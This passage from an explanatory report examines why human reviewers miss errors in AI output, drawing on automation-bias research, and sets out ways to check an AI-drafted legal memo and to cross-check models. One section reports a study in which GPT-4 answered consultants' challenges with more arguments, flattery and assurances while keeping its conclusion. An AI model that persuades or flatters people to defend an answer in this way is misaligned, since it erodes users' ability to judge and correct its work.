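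Experience offers only partial protection. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists, but they were still wrong more than half the time. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions strongly influenced the doses, and clinical experience did not predict how the doctors responded. That study measured the influence of AI advice in general, not only of wrong advice.

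Long experience did not stop the NHS screening readers from missing cancers that the AI had not marked. They had found most of the 14 cancers six weeks earlier without AI, so they had the skill to find them. An expert can look at a harmless spot the system has marked and recognise what it is, but to find a cancer the system has missed, the expert has to search the whole image without relying on the system.

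In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, general medical experience was also not enough for doctors to detect the false labels. The doctors had practised for an average of 13 years in the first experiment and 11 in the second, yet they showed the same pattern the researchers had previously found in members of the public. Testing whether a classification works requires different knowledge from practising medicine, and the researchers suggest that doctors trained in clinical research might have done better. Qazi's trial suggests that a general course on AI is not enough protection, although the course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

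AI output often helps less experienced reviewers the most, but its errors can also mislead them the most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Biased lists markedly reduced the improvement. Similarly, the residents in the aneurysm study found every real aneurysm with the software but accepted more of its false alarms.

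An organisation therefore cannot infer a reviewer's detection rate from seniority. A hospital might reasonably have its specialists dismiss false alarms. If it also relies on them to find what the system missed, it needs to measure how often they do, using cases with known misses.

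## Why do competent reviewers miss errors?

When using AI, the NHS screening readers in the last chapter missed cancers they had the skill to find. Psychologists studied such lapses long before language models existed, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and X-ray reading. Their experiments point to several causes, but researchers have tested only some of these on text from language models.

### Attention

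In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students flew a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced when a gauge needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

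Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In a simulator study, a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other indicators showed nothing wrong. Every pilot shut down the engine, and about two thirds later remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain missed errors mainly by attention. Once an aid has worked well for a while, people with several tasks look at the underlying information less often and attend to their other tasks instead. The aid is usually right, so nothing goes wrong and the habit grows stronger. When the aid is wrong, they either have not looked at the evidence against it or have looked without taking it in. In later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis after opening every display that contradicted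 it. A log showing that a reviewer opened a patient's record is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

How often people miss an automated system's failures depends heavily on their workload. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They caught 33 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. Handing the task back to the person from time to time also helps, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*.

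Telling reviewers about automation bias seems to help much less than changing the system's design or their workload. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices. If they are right, the EU AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will achieve little unless the provider or deployer also changes the design or workload.

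### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

When targets are rare, people give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. In the first chapter's terms, their criterion rises, even if they are just as good at telling a tool from a hairdryer.

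Wolfe and colleagues later found that radiologists in a hospital also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. They added 50 mammograms showing cancer to the normal workload over several months, and radiologists missed 30 percent of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

In simple searches, some of these misses happen because people press a key too quickly. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, although Wolfe's group still found it in harder searches.

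If these miss rates applied to AI output, improving an AI system would make its reviewers less vigilant. In 1,000 outputs, a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time makes 100 errors, and a reviewer who misses 16 percent of them lets 16 through. A system that is wrong 1 percent of the time makes 10 errors, and a reviewer who misses 30 percent of them lets 3 through. The better system still lets fewer errors through, and would do so even if the reviewer missed all 10. But the reviewer now catches 7 of 10 errors instead of 84 of 100, so an organisation that measured its reviewers on the old system would overestimate how much protection they give on the new one.

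In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. If the machine was introduced because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may also be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right. According to slides from NASA, a more automated system helps more when it works and causes greater problems when it fails.

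### Seeing an answer first

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even if it is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect, called anchoring, in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 typically guessed that African countries made up 25 percent of the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 typically guessed 45 percent. An AI system's answer is likely to be a stronger anchor than a number from a wheel, because it is usually informative.

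An analysis in prose may also narrow what the reviewer looks for. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) considers an engineer reviewing an AI-generated list of hazards for a robot that looks after elderly people at home. If the list is mostly about collisions and mechanical faults, the engineer will easily think of more of them, but may never ask how someone with dementia would react to the robot. The engineer can see progress when checking the listed hazards, but a search for missing ones has no obvious end. If the engineer thinks of an unlisted hazard, they may doubt their own judgment because the list omits it.

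This would explain why omission errors are so hard to prevent, but it is theory. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort checking what the AI system found, but did not measure it.

AI output can still anchor reviewers who form their own view first. In the Milan mammography experiment from the last chapter, radiologists who had already recorded a correct reading still changed it towards the AI's wrong rating about a third of the time. Having to argue against the anchor may work better. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. The price influenced the experts much less if they first had to say what might be wrong with that price.

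### Persuasive reasons

A recommendation that comes with reasons can feel as if someone has already checked it. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether product reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system. People were more likely to accept the system's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. The studies of wording in an earlier chapter also found that longer explanations from language models raised readers' confidence without being more accurate.

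AI can mislead professionals too. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. Graders rated the AI users' recommendations as better written and argued, even when they were wrong. A manager would therefore have found those recommendations harder to review than the unaided work. The consultants were solving the problem themselves rather than checking a finished draft, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors.

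Reasons do less harm when they are specific enough to check against the record, like the precise drug details in the chapter on wording.

### The cost of checking

A statement is worth checking if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm of missing the error, outweighs the effort of checking. A two-minute search for a court case is easily worth it. Comparing a summary with a 300-page medical record may take as long as writing the summary, in which case the AI system has saved no time. Reviewers under pressure to be productive can then save time only by not checking properly.

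In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues studied over-reliance on AI by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI system that sometimes gave the wrong exit. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce over-reliance. On hard mazes, explanations reduced it if they made checking the answer much quicker than solving the maze. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they could earn more money for a correct one.

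Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, works out what this trade-off means for better AI systems. In the model, a recruiter decides whether a job candidate is good. The AI system gives the candidate a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and a parameter $a$ measures how informative its scores are. If a share $p$ of all candidates are good, the probability that this one is good is

$$P(\text{good}\mid s)=\frac{p\,s^{a-1}}{p\,s^{a-1}+(1-p)(1-s)^{a-1}}$$

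Examining the application costs the recruiter $C$ and always reveals the truth. It is worthwhile only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between $C$ and $1-C$, since otherwise the answer already seems clear enough. The table assumes that half of the candidates are good and that $C$ is a tenth of the value of a correct decision.

| Accuracy of the AI system alone | Applications the recruiter does not examine | Final decisions that are wrong |
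|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |

In a model of a recruiter who reviews applications with an AI system, raising the system's accuracy from 75 to 87.5 percent makes the final decisions worse, because the recruiter examines far fewer applications. Raising it further makes the decisions better again. The recruiter examines fewer applications because saving effort matters more to them than avoiding the extra errors, not because they are careless. A rejected applicant may not accept that trade-off, since they bear the errors and save no effort. The model assumes that a recruiter who examines an application always judges it correctly, which makes human effort more valuable than it usually is.

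### What happened when recruiters got a better AI system

Dell'Acqua then tested the prediction with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 applications solely on the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications were built from an international survey of adult skills that included test scores for this ability. Some recruiters had no AI system. Others had one that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or almost always, and they knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters could earn a bonus for accuracy.

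Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Recruiters with the 75 percent system spent 9 to 10 seconds longer, and those with the 85 percent system took about as long as those without AI. The title is therefore slightly misleading, because the worse system apparently made people work harder than they would have on their own, and the better system did not make them work less. The number of sections they opened did not differ significantly between the groups.

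The effect on accuracy is doubtful. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the worse system and 74.4 percent with the better one. The difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the worse system did better only on a scale that also counted their confidence, and that result was borderline.

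Collins also points out that recruiters with the better system did worse than the 85 percent it would have achieved alone. By that measure, they would have done better by following it more. The two groups' instructions gave different percentages, but they also described one system as having performed "very well" and the other "well". These descriptions might have influenced the recruiters more than the percentages did.

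Seeing generative AI make errors also makes people less willing to use it, though not by much. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. At the failure rates participants had just seen, that chance was worth an average of 45, 35 and 25 cents. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, so a reviewer who has seen an AI system make an elementary mistake may not become especially suspicious of it. However, the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not how carefully people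 checked its work.

### Time pressure

If reviewers miss errors because checking takes time and effort, they should accept more wrong output when they are in a hurry. Experiments only partly confirm this. The pathologists in the last chapter did not abandon right answers more often under a time limit, although their errors became larger. In a 2009 study by Stephen Rice and David Keller, people searching aerial photographs relied more on an automated aid when they had to be quick, which improved their results if the aid was highly reliable.

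Part of the explanation may be that these participants had all the evidence on the screen. A time limit gives someone examining a tissue image less time to look at it, but an auditor who has to request a contract may not get to see it at all. Also, researchers set the time limit in an experiment, whereas in an organisation the limit can result from the AI system itself. Siddique argues that managers who see a draft appear in minutes will allow less time for the whole analysis, which leaves less time to think about what the draft has missed. That is plausible, but no experiment described here has measured it.

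### Accountability

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people check more carefully when they expect to have to justify themselves. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors with an automated aid. Accountability for other things, such as responding quickly, did not reduce these errors. A hospital that holds its radiologists accountable for reports per hour should therefore not expect them to check as carefully as they might if they were accountable for accuracy.

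The results with professional pilots were weaker. Telling them they would have to explain their performance made no clear difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

In a 1999 review of general research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that holding people accountable improves their thinking only under particular conditions. People must know before they make a decision that they will have to explain it, and they must not know what answer their audience wants. It also helps more if the audience is interested in how they reached the decision than if it is interested only in the outcome. Reviewers of AI output often know which answer is safer for them. A radiologist who expects a jury to be harsher on doctors who overrule AI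 may respond to accountability by agreeing with the AI more often.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge also warned that operators lose the skills they no longer practise, and then have to take over when something has gone wrong. The same could happen to a reviewer who only edits AI drafts. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a similar warning from the European Parliament that people working alongside AI systems may miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills.

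The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, where doctors had begun to use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. Sánchez treats the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because other changes between the two periods, such as different patients or a heavier workload, could have contributed to the drop.

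A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
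| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The experienced doctors may have had little improvement to lose because the system had not helped them.

The trial does not rule out a loss of skill, however. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their individual results are not very informative. Neither study followed doctors through years of AI use. Reviewers who still do part of the work unaided should be the least likely to lose skill,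 but neither study compared doctors who did more unaided work with those who did less.

### Which causes apply to language models?

| Cause | Main evidence | Evidence with language-model output |
|---|---|---|
| Attention drawn to other tasks | Flight simulations | Indirect: doctors miss errors in drafts, but the studies did not measure attention |
| Rare errors | Visual search and mammography | None on detection; people who saw fewer errors relied more on a generative tool |
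| Seeing an answer first | Numerical estimates and medical images | Indirect: wrong advice lowers accuracy, but anchoring is only one possible reason |
| Persuasive reasons | Experiments with AI explanations | Direct, though mostly with lay people |
| Cost of checking | Mazes with a simulated AI system | Some: lay people opened fewer sources when a display laid out the arguments |
| Accountability for the wrong thing | Flight simulations | None |
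| Loss of skill | Colonoscopy | None with experienced professionals |

The evidence that persuasive reasons lead reviewers to miss errors is the strongest, because researchers changed the wording of language models' answers and saw people's reliance change with it. The evidence about attention and the rarity of errors comes from older automation. Both probably matter for text as well, since they depend on how people divide limited effort rather than on the kind of machine they are checking. But the size of the effect could be quite different. A false sentence need not look unusual, so a reader cannot scan a paragraph for it the way a radiologist scans an image for a bright spot.

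The closest evidence on skill comes from learners. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved more practice problems but scored 17 percent lower than other students on an exam without it. Because these students had not already learned the skill being tested, the result is more relevant to trainees who learn their profession by reviewing AI drafts than to the specialists who review them now.

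## How can a reviewer find an error that nothing in the text signals?

Most errors in AI-generated analysis come with no hedge or other warning. To find them, a reviewer has to compare the analysis with something outside it, such as the cited judgment, the client's file or a fresh calculation. The right comparison depends on the kind of error. The examples below come from an imaginary legal memo about a dismissed employee.

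| Kind of error | Example | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A judgment that no court gave | Look the case up in a legal database |
| Real source that does not support the claim | A judgment that decided the opposite | Read the relevant passage |
| Wrong fact from the file | The wrong date for the dismissal letter | Open the letter and the proof of delivery |
| Calculation slip | A deadline counted in months instead of days | Recalculate from the evidence |
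| Outdated rule | A time limit that parliament has since changed | Read the current text and the date it took effect |
| Invalid inference | "She signed for the letter, so she accepted the dismissal" | Ask whether the conclusion could be false even if the reasons are true |
| False premise in the question | The question calls someone an employee who was a contractor | Compare the question itself with the file |
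| Omission | An exception that extends the deadline | Read the file and the law without the memo |

Close reading can reveal an invalid inference, and it can reveal a calculation error if the memo shows its figures. A memo can contain any of the other errors and still be coherent.

### Sources that do not exist or do not support the claim

Language models are bad at recalling citations. Chen and Yin (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, asked 21 models for case citations without giving them a database, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. Legal research tools avoid most invented citations by retrieving real documents first, but they can still misdescribe those documents.

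In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put about 200 questions to three such tools and found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about fraudulent loans to the US Supreme Court, which had held the opposite. The LexisNexis tool presented a rule on vehicle searches as current law while citing the judgment that had overturned it. Other Westlaw answers relied on an overruled case without citing it, so the reader had no source to check. A legal statement without a citation is therefore unchecked, even if it sounds familiar.

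The tools were most accurate on 22 questions with a false premise, but some of those premises were absurd. One question involved a pedestrian charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) identifies ordinary misconceptions as a greater concern, because a lay person may include one in a question and a model may then base its answer on it.

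beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* cautions that these products have changed since 2024. LegalTech Monitor's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that legal and general AI systems matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on research questions in a 2025 benchmark by the testing company Vals AI. But beSpacific also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. A tool that is more accurate than lawyers on average can still misdescribe a case on which a memo depends.

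Some citation errors are much harder to find than others, even for AI systems built to look for them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave several systems access to legal databases and web search. GPT-5 found 95 percent of quotations altered by a word or two, 83 percent of misdescribed holdings and 53 percent of wrong page numbers. About 59 percent of the passages it flagged contained no planted error. The systems also found more than ten citation mistakes that the people who wrote the briefs had made years earlier.

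Incomplete databases caused some of the false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener, a free collection of US judgments, did not return. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. A reviewer who can't find a case in a free database should try a commercial one, or ask the court, before concluding that the case doesn't exist.

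Finding the right case is easier than confirming that it supports the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a legal passage and the text it cited. They caught 93 to 100 percent of citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions, because they tended to accept any page on the right topic.

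Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models whole judgments and asked whether each judgment supported, contradicted or did not address a claim. The best model classified 97 percent of the claims correctly. On average, the seven models accepted as supported 4 percent of the claims that the judgment contradicted and 15 percent of those it did not address. Some of the accepted claims were good law that the models had learned elsewhere, and an experienced lawyer could easily make the same mistake of accepting a citation because the claim is correct. It is safer to look for a passage that supports the claim than to look for one that contradicts it, and to reject the citation if no supporting passage exists.

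The passage must also have enough authority for the claim it supports. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a blog post, a dissenting opinion and a controlling statute support different kinds of claims.

### A memo with four errors

Suppose that a lawyer asks an AI system on 1 October 2026 whether a dismissed client can still sue. The law, the case and the client are all invented. The memo makes five claims:

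1. The Employment Claims Act gives an employee 180 days to sue after receiving written notice of dismissal.
2. The client received the notice on 2 March.
3. The deadline was therefore 2 September.
4. In *Marlow v. Denby*, the court held that judges have no power to accept a late claim.
5. The client can no longer sue.

Only the first claim is right. The memo expresses no doubt about any of them.

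Before opening the memo, the reviewer reads the question, skims the file and writes down a provisional answer: "It may be too late, depending on when the letter arrived and whether anything extends the deadline." This doesn't prevent anchoring, as the Milan mammography experiment showed. But the reviewer now has two questions to check the memo against, and the memo doesn't cover whether anything extends the deadline.

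The reviewer next splits the memo into separate claims and marks the ones the conclusion depends on. To decide which to mark, the reviewer can ask whether the conclusion would still hold if the claim were false. A mistake about the client's job title probably wouldn't matter here, but a mistake in any of the first four claims could. One sentence can contain several claims. The sentence about *Marlow* implies that the case exists, that the court held what the memo attributes to it, and that no later court or statute has changed the rule.

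The reviewer then opens the primary evidence for each marked claim. The Act confirms the 180 days. The dismissal letter is dated 2 March, but a courier's receipt shows that the client signed for it on 12 March, so the AI system used the date on the letter as the date of receipt. The judgment in *Marlow* does contain the words "no power to accept a late claim", but they come from the employer's argument, which the court rejected. The court accepted a claim filed six days late by an employee in hospital. A search for the quoted words would have seemed to confirm the memo, so the reviewer has to read enough of the surrounding text to see whose position they express. Magesh and colleagues found a real example in which Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised users' rights in a virtual world, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

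Evidence that looks official may need checking too. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the documents. They could not have established any of this by reading the false transcripts more carefully.

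After checking the facts, the reviewer recalculates the deadline from the evidence without looking at the memo's result. Counting 180 days from 12 March gives 8 September. The memo counted six calendar months instead, which would give the wrong deadline even if its starting date of 2 March were correct, because 180 days from 2 March end on 29 August.

To find omissions, the reviewer sets the memo aside and goes through the file, checking whether the memo accounts for each document. The memo omits two letters, which show that the client filed an internal appeal against the dismissal on 20 March and that the employer rejected it on 24 April. The reviewer also reads the sections of the Act around the one the memo cites, and finds that the time limit stops running while an internal appeal is pending, which extends the deadline by 35 days.

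| Stage of the review | Correction | Deadline | Position on 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo as written | None | 2 September | 29 days late |
| Opening the evidence | Notice arrived on 12 March | 12 September | 19 days late |
| Recalculating | 180 days, not six months | 8 September | 23 days late |
| Reading for omissions | Appeal stopped the clock for 35 days | 13 October | 12 days left |

A reviewer who checked every sentence of the memo correctly but never looked for omissions would still have told the client that it was too late. The arithmetic slip could also harm the client, though it looks minor by comparison. If it were the only error left, the lawyer would believe the deadline was 17 October. A claim filed on 15 October would be late, and the client would have to rely on the court's power in *Marlow* to accept it.

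The reviewer now looks for anything that would make the new conclusion false. The client might have received the letter by email before the courier delivered it. The appeal might have been invalid and so might not have stopped the clock. The client might have been a contractor, whom the Act does not cover. By checking the emails, the appeal rules and the contract, the reviewer tests their own reasoning as well as the memo's. This step is also the best chance to catch a false premise, because every earlier step relied on the client being an employee. A reviewer who had missed the appeal could still have found the rule that stops the clock by asking what would make "too late" false.

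Finally, the reviewer records which claims they checked, against which documents, and which version of the memo they approved. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had removed fabricated authorities from an AI draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. The doctor's practice in London made the same mistake with the false diabetes diagnosis. With a record of the approved version, someone can check that it matches the document about to go out.

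### Why spot checks miss isolated errors

Checking a few claims at random is much quicker, but it usually misses a single error. If one claim in 20 is wrong and the reviewer checks five at random, the chance of missing it is

$$1 - \frac{5}{20} = 75\%$$

If one of a memo's 20 claims is wrong, a reviewer who picks claims at random would have to check 18 of them to have a 90 percent chance of finding it. If two are wrong, a check of five misses both 55 percent of the time. A spot check of the memo's claims can't find an omission, because the missing point isn't among them.

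A reviewer with time for only five checks should check the claims that the conclusion depends on, because an error elsewhere matters less. Random sampling is more useful for estimating how often a tool errs across hundreds of memos than for clearing a particular memo.

### How many errors do careful readers find?

Experts miss many planted errors in documents that people wrote. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious medical paper with ten major errors to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, and 203 of them returned a review. Reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper found 39 percent of the major errors, and those who recommended accepting it found 17 percent. Two thirds of all reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

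Sara Schroter and colleagues got similar results in 2008 with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first test paper. Short training courses made little difference to how many they found in later papers.

Journal reviewers may stop once they have found enough to reject a paper, so these rates probably understate what they could find if they searched for every error. Raymond Panko's 1999 experiment comes closer to such a search. Students inspected a spreadsheet for planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors, and groups found 83 percent.

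No AI system wrote these documents, and the rates would differ for other material. But the results show that reviewers normally miss errors even without automation bias, and that a second and third reader can find some of what the first one missed. The journal reviewers also had no access to the underlying data. A lawyer who opens the courier's receipt is much more likely to find a wrong date than someone who can only judge whether the memo sounds right.

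### Asking the model whether it is sure

The easiest shortcut is to ask the model "Are you sure?", which leads it to correct some wrong answers and abandon some right ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects in four small open models by challenging their answers to multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. The challenge did not improve the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-4B, when it could write only a short reply. With room to reason at length, the model corrected 43 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 14 percent of its right ones, raising its accuracy from 66 to about 72 percent.

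The same question would make a more accurate model worse if it changed its answers at the same rates. Write $a$ for the share of answers that are right at first, $c$ for the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and $k$ for the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)c - ak$$

which is positive only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B on these questions, the break-even point is 76 percent. Suppose a system with the same habits writes 1,000 statements and 950 are right. Challenging all of them would correct about 22 errors and introduce about 129 new ones. On a set of easier science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 4 percent of its right answers, and the break-even point rose to 93 percent.

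A reviewer can avoid the new errors by checking the evidence when an answer changes, instead of accepting the change as a correction. In the example, about one in seven of the changed answers would have been wrong originally, compared with one in 20 statements overall. These changes are worth following up, but more than half of the errors would remain uncorrected after the challenge.

Larger models may differ in how often they change their answers when challenged. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four leading models with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some gave up correct answers and others kept them, and their initial accuracy did not explain the difference. A reviewer who doesn't know how a particular model reacts to being challenged can't learn much from whether it changes its answer.

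Doubt is most useful when it is directed at the step that contains the error. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models state their confidence at each step of a mathematical solution, and none of them detected its own errors. When Theron inserted a confidence of 10 percent at the step with the error, the models corrected it 4 to 23 percentage points more often than when the inserted figure was 95 percent. Inserting the same doubt at correct steps made models discard valid reasoning and cut the share of problems they solved by up to 23 points. In the memo, asking the model about the date of receipt would therefore be more promising than asking whether the whole analysis is right, but a reviewer who already suspects the date can just check the courier's receipt.

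### When the model argues back

A model may also respond to a challenge with more arguments for a wrong answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically added statistics and other support for it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider range of arguments.

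The blogger Stephen Downes objects that the study used OpenAI's 2023 model and that the business problem may not have had one correct answer. If there wasn't one, the model was not necessarily wrong to defend its recommendation. The findings are also nearly the opposite of the results in which models abandoned correct answers too easily. A model may defend its answer or abandon it, and neither reaction is good evidence about whether the answer was right.

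A long reply can also give the reviewer more claims to check than the original answer. A reviewer does better to ask the model for the document and page that support the claim, then open that page outside the chat. If the lawyer asked why the deadline was 2 September, the model could explain the six-month calculation at length, but asking for proof of delivery would lead the lawyer to the receipt.

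### Asking again

Asking a model the same question in several separate conversations can reveal an unstable answer. If the memo's deadline is 2 September in one version and 13 October in another, at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed models' answers to difficult science questions, each asked 50 times. For 77 percent of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its attempts. Those consistent answers were wrong 48 percent of the time, barely below its overall error rate of 52 percent.

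Consistency was more informative for some other models. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its consistent answers were wrong 28 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent overall. In a smaller test, the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 20 and 37 percent. The more advanced Claude Opus 4.7 gave consistent answers more often, but 36 percent of those answers were wrong. These were exceptionally hard multiple-choice questions, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary memos. They do show that a reviewer shouldn't assume a stronger model's repeated answer is more trustworthy than a weaker one's.

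### Asking a second model

A second model helps only with errors that it does not share with the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as a formula. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

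Suppose the first model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the second accepts 5 percent. If their errors were unrelated, both models would accept only 5 of every 1,000 false claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.26, both would accept about 22. That is far fewer than the 100 the first model would accept on its own, but more than four times as many as a reviewer would expect if the errors were unrelated.

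Choosing a model from a different company may do little to solve this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairs from different model families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent, and with another method it was slightly higher. The accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as its family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to share more of their errors, so using better models does not necessarily make the checks more independent.

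Taking a vote among many models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but a reviewer who didn't already know the answer could not tell which model to believe.

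Demir and Canbaz are more optimistic, because at least one of the seven models was right on all but 8 of their 3,396 claims about judgments. They suggest using votes or a series of checkers. Their figures support using disagreement as a warning more than they support voting. A majority of the models was right on about 95 percent of the claims, slightly less than the 97 percent the best model achieved alone. But if any model disagrees with the others, the reviewer has a specific claim to look up.

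Another easy test is to ask a model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether the notice arrived before 10 March and whether it arrived on or after that date. If the model accepts both, one of its answers is wrong, and the reviewer can see this without knowing the right answer. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, such contradictions exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their text answers, depending on the material. In the remaining cases, at least one model had accepted the false version and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer.

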